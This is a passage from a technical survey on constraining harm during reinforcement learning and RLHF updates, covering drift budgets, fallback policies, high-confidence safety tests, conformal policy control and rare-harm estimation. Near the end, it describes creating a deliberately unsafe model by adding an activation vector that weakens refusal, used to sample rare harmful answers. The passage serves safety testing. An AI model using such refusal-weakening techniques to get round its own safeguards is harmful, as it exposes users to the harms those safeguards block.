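This assumes that every update moves the policy in the same direction, which might happen if training steadily rewards one behaviour. If the directions were random, the divergence after 100 updates would average only about 0.5.

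If KL divergence is measured from the starting policy, a limit of 0.5 nats would stop training in this example after 10 updates. Another option is to keep a running total of the change from each update. That total can't be a sum of KL divergences, because after 10 updates the sum would be a tenth of the true divergence from the starting policy. Total variation works because the distance from the start can never exceed the sum of the distances between successive policies. By Pinsker's inequality, each update here changes the policy by at most 0.05 in total variation, so the total after 10 updates is at most 0.5.

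Allowances for harm can accumulate in the same way. If a rule lets each update raise harm by 0.001 over the previous policy, 100 updates can use up the limit of 0.10. The ledger avoids this by comparing every policy with the same fixed limit.

Lu and colleagues found drift in robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. They left the main model unchanged and trained a small network to choose the random noise that the main model uses to generate actions. In one simulated test with the SAC algorithm, removing the limit on this noise let the network's outputs drift further from their starting point, and the best success rate fell from 93.4% to 32.0%.

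On a real robot placing beads, SAC had a noise limit of 5, and some outputs came within 0.04 of it. The robot touched the table unintentionally. Lu and colleagues point out that a noise limit gives no guarantee about collisions or force.

### Falling back on a known safe policy

Early in training, the allowances for uncertainty can be so large that no policy passes the check. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* with a policy that developers already know to be safe by a margin ξ. The algorithm runs this policy whenever its uncertainty about the policy's safety score is more than half of ξ. Otherwise, it looks for the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic safety estimate meets the limit.

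Kitamura and colleagues first analyse a one-step version of the problem. They prove that every policy the algorithm runs is safe with high probability, and that the number of fallbacks grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. It also grows as 1/ξ², so halving the safe policy's margin may quadruple the number of fallbacks. They extend the safety guarantee to longer tasks, but their proofs require rewards, costs and dynamics to be linear in known features, which isn't the case for most neural-network policies.

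### What a margin costs

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when a cost limit restricts the best achievable reward, every optimal policy has an expected cost exactly at the limit. Any margin below the limit then reduces the achievable reward. CPO's multiplier ν gives a rough estimate of the reward lost per unit of margin. If ν is 0.80, as in the earlier two-parameter example, the ledger's total margin of 0.05 lowers reward by about 0.04. The loss per unit usually rises as the margin grows, because the policy first makes the changes that lose the least reward for each unit of cost they remove.

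Part of this reward gap comes from uncertainty, which better measurement can reduce. When Chen and colleagues doubled the number of comparisons per update in the low-noise synthetic task, the gap fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while the smallest margin barely changed, from 0.081 to 0.080.

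## Testing an update before accepting it

An error budget depends on quantities such as the curvature M, which developers can rarely confirm for a neural network. They can instead train a candidate policy by any method and measure its cost on data kept out of training. They add an allowance for sampling error to the average measured cost to get an upper confidence bound, and accept the candidate only if this bound is within the cost limit. The allowance doesn't depend on how far the candidate has moved from the current policy.

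In the gate example, the surrogate predicted a cost of 0.0099 for the policy with p = q = 0.5, whose true cost is 0.25. Twenty runs of that policy have a 99.7% chance of including at least one harmful run, but detecting the problem this way requires running the policy.

### Why the test needs separate data

Training favours candidates that look safe on the training data, including those that look safe by luck. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true cost of 0.10, and each cost estimate has an independent standard error of 0.01. The lowest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.081, even though each estimate is unbiased. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect the "optimizer's curse". Estimating the chosen candidate's cost again on new data removes the bias, because the new errors are independent of the ones that influenced the choice.

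*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) sets out a general framework for such tests. A Seldonian algorithm keeps the probability of returning an unsafe solution below a level δ that the user chooses. When there is too little data to show that a solution is safe, the algorithm may return "No Solution Found". The developer can then go back to an existing baseline, but the framework doesn't require the baseline to be safe. An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" meets the definition, so researchers also have to look for algorithms that return it less often.

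### High-confidence RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, applies this framework to language models. Like Safe RLHF, the method (HC-RLHF) uses separate learned scores for helpfulness and harm. It divides the prompts into a training set and a test set and trains a candidate on the first. The candidate then answers the test prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. With m test prompts, the upper confidence limit is:

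average cost + t × (standard deviation of the costs)/√m

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-test. The experiments use δ = 0.1, for which t is about 1.28. If the result is within the limit, HC-RLHF returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Training uses a stricter constraint than the final test so that the candidate is likely to pass. The average cost plus K standard deviations must stay within the limit, where K is four times the t-test allowance for a training batch plus twice the allowance for the test set. With a batch of 128 answers and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.5, while the final test adds only 0.02 standard deviations. The larger margin compensates for evaluating many versions of the model on the same training data.

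The researchers trained three models and compared them with Safe RLHF. For the results in the table, they used the learned cost model to classify answers as safe or unsafe, and GPT-4o mini to compare answers on 100 unseen prompts. The table lists these comparisons as wins, ties and losses for HC-RLHF.

| Model | Safe answers | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 98–99% | – | – |
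| Qwen2.5-3B | 97–98% | 49 / 18 / 33 | 57 / 14 / 29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 46 / 25 / 29 | 55 / 15 / 30 |

To test the guarantee, one experiment repeated the whole procedure 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B and 1,000 resampled training examples. None of the 30 returned models was unsafe on a large held-out dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, the most that δ allows, 30 independent trials would have a 4% chance of no failures. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test rejects unsafe candidates.

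A further experiment tested both methods on Llama-3.2-3B at five harm-score limits from 0 down to −12, where lower scores mean less harm. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. The experiment used only one training run per method at each limit.

### What a pass leaves open

The guarantee applies to the learned cost score, so it doesn't cover harms that the cost model doesn't detect. The zero point of the score is also arbitrary. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons between pairs of answers, so adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well but could turn a pass into a failure. Safe RLHF includes extra training terms that push harmful answers' scores up and harmless ones' down, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out.

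Testing an update before accepting it relies on users sending the same mix of prompts after deployment as in the test. But harmful prompts may become more common, and users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

The t-test is exact only if the average cost is normally distributed, which is approximately true for large samples. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls an algorithm "semi-safe" if its guarantee depends on a false but reasonable assumption such as this. The approximation is poor for rare harms. Suppose the cost is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and one answer in 10,000 is harmful. A test of 4,000 answers has a 67% chance of containing no harmful ones. If it contains none, the standard deviation is zero, so the t-test puts the upper limit on the average cost at zero at any confidence level. Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper offers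 as an alternative, gives a limit of 0.019 at 95% confidence.

Finally, the test checks only the average loss of safety. A limit of 0.05 on that average still allows a loss of 0.12 on 40% of prompts, as Entesari and Fazlyab's proof implies. *SMC-ES* (2026) instead limits the probability that a control policy breaks a safety constraint, or earns less than a declared reward, in any one scenario.

### Capping a policy instead of rejecting it

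HC-RLHF either accepts a model or rejects it. Prinster and colleagues' method, conformal policy control (CPC), instead makes an untested policy behave more like a safe one until its estimated risk is acceptable. It requires a safe policy whose expected harm is already within the user's tolerance α, and records of what that policy did. It then caps the new policy's probabilities:

capped probability ∝ min(new probability, β × safe probability)

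A very small β returns the safe policy, and a very large one returns the new policy unchanged. Suppose the safe policy takes a harmful action 1% of the time and the new policy takes it 50% of the time. With β = 5, the cap reduces the harmful action's probability from 0.5 to 0.05 and leaves the harmless action at 0.5. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 gives a harm rate of 9.1%. This is 9.1 times the safe policy's rate, so the ratio can exceed β.

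The system can apply the cap by rejection sampling, without further training. It draws an action from the new policy and keeps it with probability β × safe probability/new probability, or always if this exceeds 1. If it rejects the action, it draws again. In the example, it keeps every harmless action and a tenth of the harmful ones, so it needs about 1.8 draws for each action it takes. When β is small, drawing from the safe policy and rejecting some of its actions is more efficient.

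### Choosing the cap

CPC estimates the harm at a given β by weighting each record from the safe policy by the capped probability divided by the safe policy's probability. It then adds an imaginary record with the largest weight and the worst possible harm, to allow for the next, unseen action. CPC starts with a very small β and raises it until the weighted average harm exceeds α, then uses the last β that kept the average at or below α.

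The table shows the result for the example with α = 0.1, assuming that exactly 1% of the records are harmful.

| Records from the safe policy | Harmful records | Largest permitted β | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.8 | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.0 | 9.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.5 | 9.9% |

With more data, the imaginary record counts for less and the policy can use more of its tolerance.

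Choosing β from the records could bring back the optimizer's curse, so the proof needs a stability assumption. Let ε be the average relative change in β when CPC replaces one record with another. Prinster and colleagues prove that, for harms between 0 and B:

expected harm ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

If α is 0.1, B is 1 and ε is 0.05, the bound is 0.145. Small datasets can make β unstable. With the 100 records in the example, replacing the only harmful record with a harmless one doubles β from 2.8 to 5.6. The average change is smaller because most replacements swap one harmless record for another. For a related method that adjusts a loss threshold instead of a policy, the expected loss is 1.5 times the tolerance in a constructed case without such stability.

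The theorem also requires exact weights, which take too much computation to calculate when the records come from several rounds of training. The practical algorithm treats all past policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples.

CPC's guarantee is weaker than a Seldonian one in that it limits harm only on average over possible calibration datasets. With α at 5%, half of those datasets could lead to a harm rate of 2% and the other half to 8%. A Seldonian test at the same limit with δ = 0.05 would have to reject nearly all the policies with an 8% harm rate.

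### Harm that the safe policy never caused

If the safe policy gives an action zero probability, β times that probability is also zero, so the capped policy never takes the action. This rules out harmful actions that the safe policy never takes, but also useful ones.

An action with a small positive probability may be missing from the records. In the example, 100 records have a 37% chance of including no harmful action. In that case, reweighting gives an estimated harm of zero for every β, and only the imaginary record limits β. It stops β at about 5.6, where the true harm rate is 10.1%, just over the tolerance.

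This protection depends on estimating the largest weight correctly. CPC takes the largest weight among samples from the new policy, so an action missing from both the records and these samples doesn't affect the choice of β. The cap still limits how much more common the action can become. With β at 5.6 in the example, an action that the safe policy takes one time in a million would have a probability of at most about ten in a million.

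### The three experiments

The first experiment tested the related method for loss thresholds, without changing a policy. GPT-3.5 had answered almost 5,000 medical questions, and GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims. The method removed claims with low confidence scores to keep the average share of false claims among the rest below a target. A stricter threshold can raise this share, which breaks an assumption of earlier conformal methods. For example, if one of three claims is false and the threshold removes a true one, the share rises from a third to a half. Over 25 random splits of the data, the new method met every target from 0.5% to 10%. It also kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more.

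In the second experiment, a model that predicts numerical outcomes chose which examples to learn from next, in datasets on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. It tended to choose examples where its predictions were uncertain, which the researchers had often marked as infeasible. CPC kept the rate of infeasible choices at the 20% target while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the restriction.

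The third used a language model with 14 million parameters to design sequences of 32 tokens in a simulation of protein design. Over 20 rounds of training, the share of invalid sequences rose above 80% without CPC. With CPC, the user could control that share, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

A failure rate of 20% or 60% may be acceptable when a failure only wastes an experiment, but not when it causes serious harm. Long chatbot answers would also be a harder test, because their likelihood ratios vary so much that rejection sampling could need many draws for each one.

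### What repeated tests cost

The error budget needed about 15,000 runs for a sampling allowance of 0.01 at 95% confidence. The table shows how this requirement grows when a developer tests many updates and divides the 5% risk of error equally among the tests:

| Tests | Permitted error per test | Runs per test | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 26,500 | 265,000 |
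| 100 | 0.05% | 38,000 | 3.8 million |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 49,500 | 49.5 million |

Each tenfold increase in the number of tests adds only about 11,500 runs per test, so most of the total comes from collecting new data for every test. Testing only the final candidate takes far fewer runs, but then nothing limits the harm that earlier policies cause during training.

Retrying after a rejection also raises the chance of accepting an unsafe update. If a developer tests a series of unsafe candidates, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can reach 50% within 14 attempts. The developer therefore has to count rejected candidates as well as accepted ones when dividing the permitted error among tests.

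### Certifying that harm is very rare

Showing by Hoeffding's inequality that a harm rate is within one in a million of the measured value would take 1.5 trillion runs. A test that allows no failures needs far fewer. Three million independent runs without harm show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million, because a true rate of one in a million would produce that result only 5% of the time. Splitting the 5% chance of error across 1,000 tests raises the requirement to about 9.9 million runs per test.

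Such a test also rejects many policies that are safe enough. A policy that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing three million runs without a failure, and one that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance.

These rates matter for widely used models, since a rate of one in a million means an average of one harmful answer a day at a million queries a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that the usual practice of checking one answer to each prompt misses most of this risk. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests and compared a single answer, always using the most likely token, with 10,000 random answers to each request:

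| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with any harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

They reduce the number of samples needed by drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, made by adding a vector to its internal activations that weakens refusal. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 10,000 times, each occurrence gets a weight of 0.001. Five hundred samples from the unsafe version would contain that answer about 50 times, while 500 from the original would probably not contain it at all.

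This method matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. But its estimate can be too low if the unsafe version rarely gives some of the harmful answers that the original gives. The result for one prompt also may not apply to another, because Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a prompt could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

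*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates across prompts instead. It estimates how likely each tested query is to produce a harmful behaviour, then uses how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries to forecast what will happen with up to a thousand times as many. This can warn developers of a problem before release, but it relies on that trend continuing beyond the tested range.

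### Who bears the harm of a test

Testing a chatbot on stored prompts harms nobody if the answers stay inside the laboratory, but each time a robot working beside people runs the candidate policy, it could cause an accident. Stopping the test at the first accident limits the damage. A policy that causes one accident per 1,000 runs would fail such a test after about 1,000 runs on average. That one accident may be acceptable if it only dents a machine, but not if it injures a worker.

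Testing an update in a simulator avoids putting people at risk, but the simulator's errors must also be accounted for. Another option is to reweight old data, which avoids running the candidate policy at all. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), an agent in a simulated driving task switched to a new policy only if a confidence limit calculated from old data showed an improvement. With plain reweighting, policies that differed greatly from the old one couldn't pass this test. Combining reweighting with a learned model led to larger gains, though most of the candidates in this experiment were good, which favoured less cautious tests.

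According to *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018), the difficulty is that reweighted returns often have heavy upper tails. Missing a rare run with a huge weight usually makes the estimated return too low, so the policy looks worse than it is if the returns are rewards, but safer than it is if they are costs. In the gate example, a batch of 1,000 runs from the old policy will probably contain no harm, in which case the new policy's estimated cost is zero.

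Reweighting the harmless runs instead solves this problem. Under the new policy, half of all runs stay outside the gate and a quarter go through and act carefully. The old data contain both kinds, so their weighted total comes to about 0.75. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the missing 0.25 could be harm. With 1,000 runs the standard error is about 0.08, which is small enough to reject the policy under a cost limit of 0.02. Approving a new policy would take much more data, because the test would have to account for at least 98% of its behaviour.

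Chatbot developers can also test an update by replaying old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take de-identified conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, keep the beginning of each and have the candidate model write the next response. Users never see the candidate's answers, and the prompts are more realistic than those in most safety tests. The Decoder reports that, in tests with GPT-5 models, this method correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time.

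But the conversations come from the old model and only the next response comes from the new one, the same substitution that makes the surrogate inaccurate. In the gate example, only 1% of the old policy's runs reach the second decision. Replaying that decision with the new policy would give a harm rate of 0.005, when the true rate is 0.25. Developers could have a simulated user continue each conversation with the new model, but the result would depend on how closely the simulated user resembles real ones.
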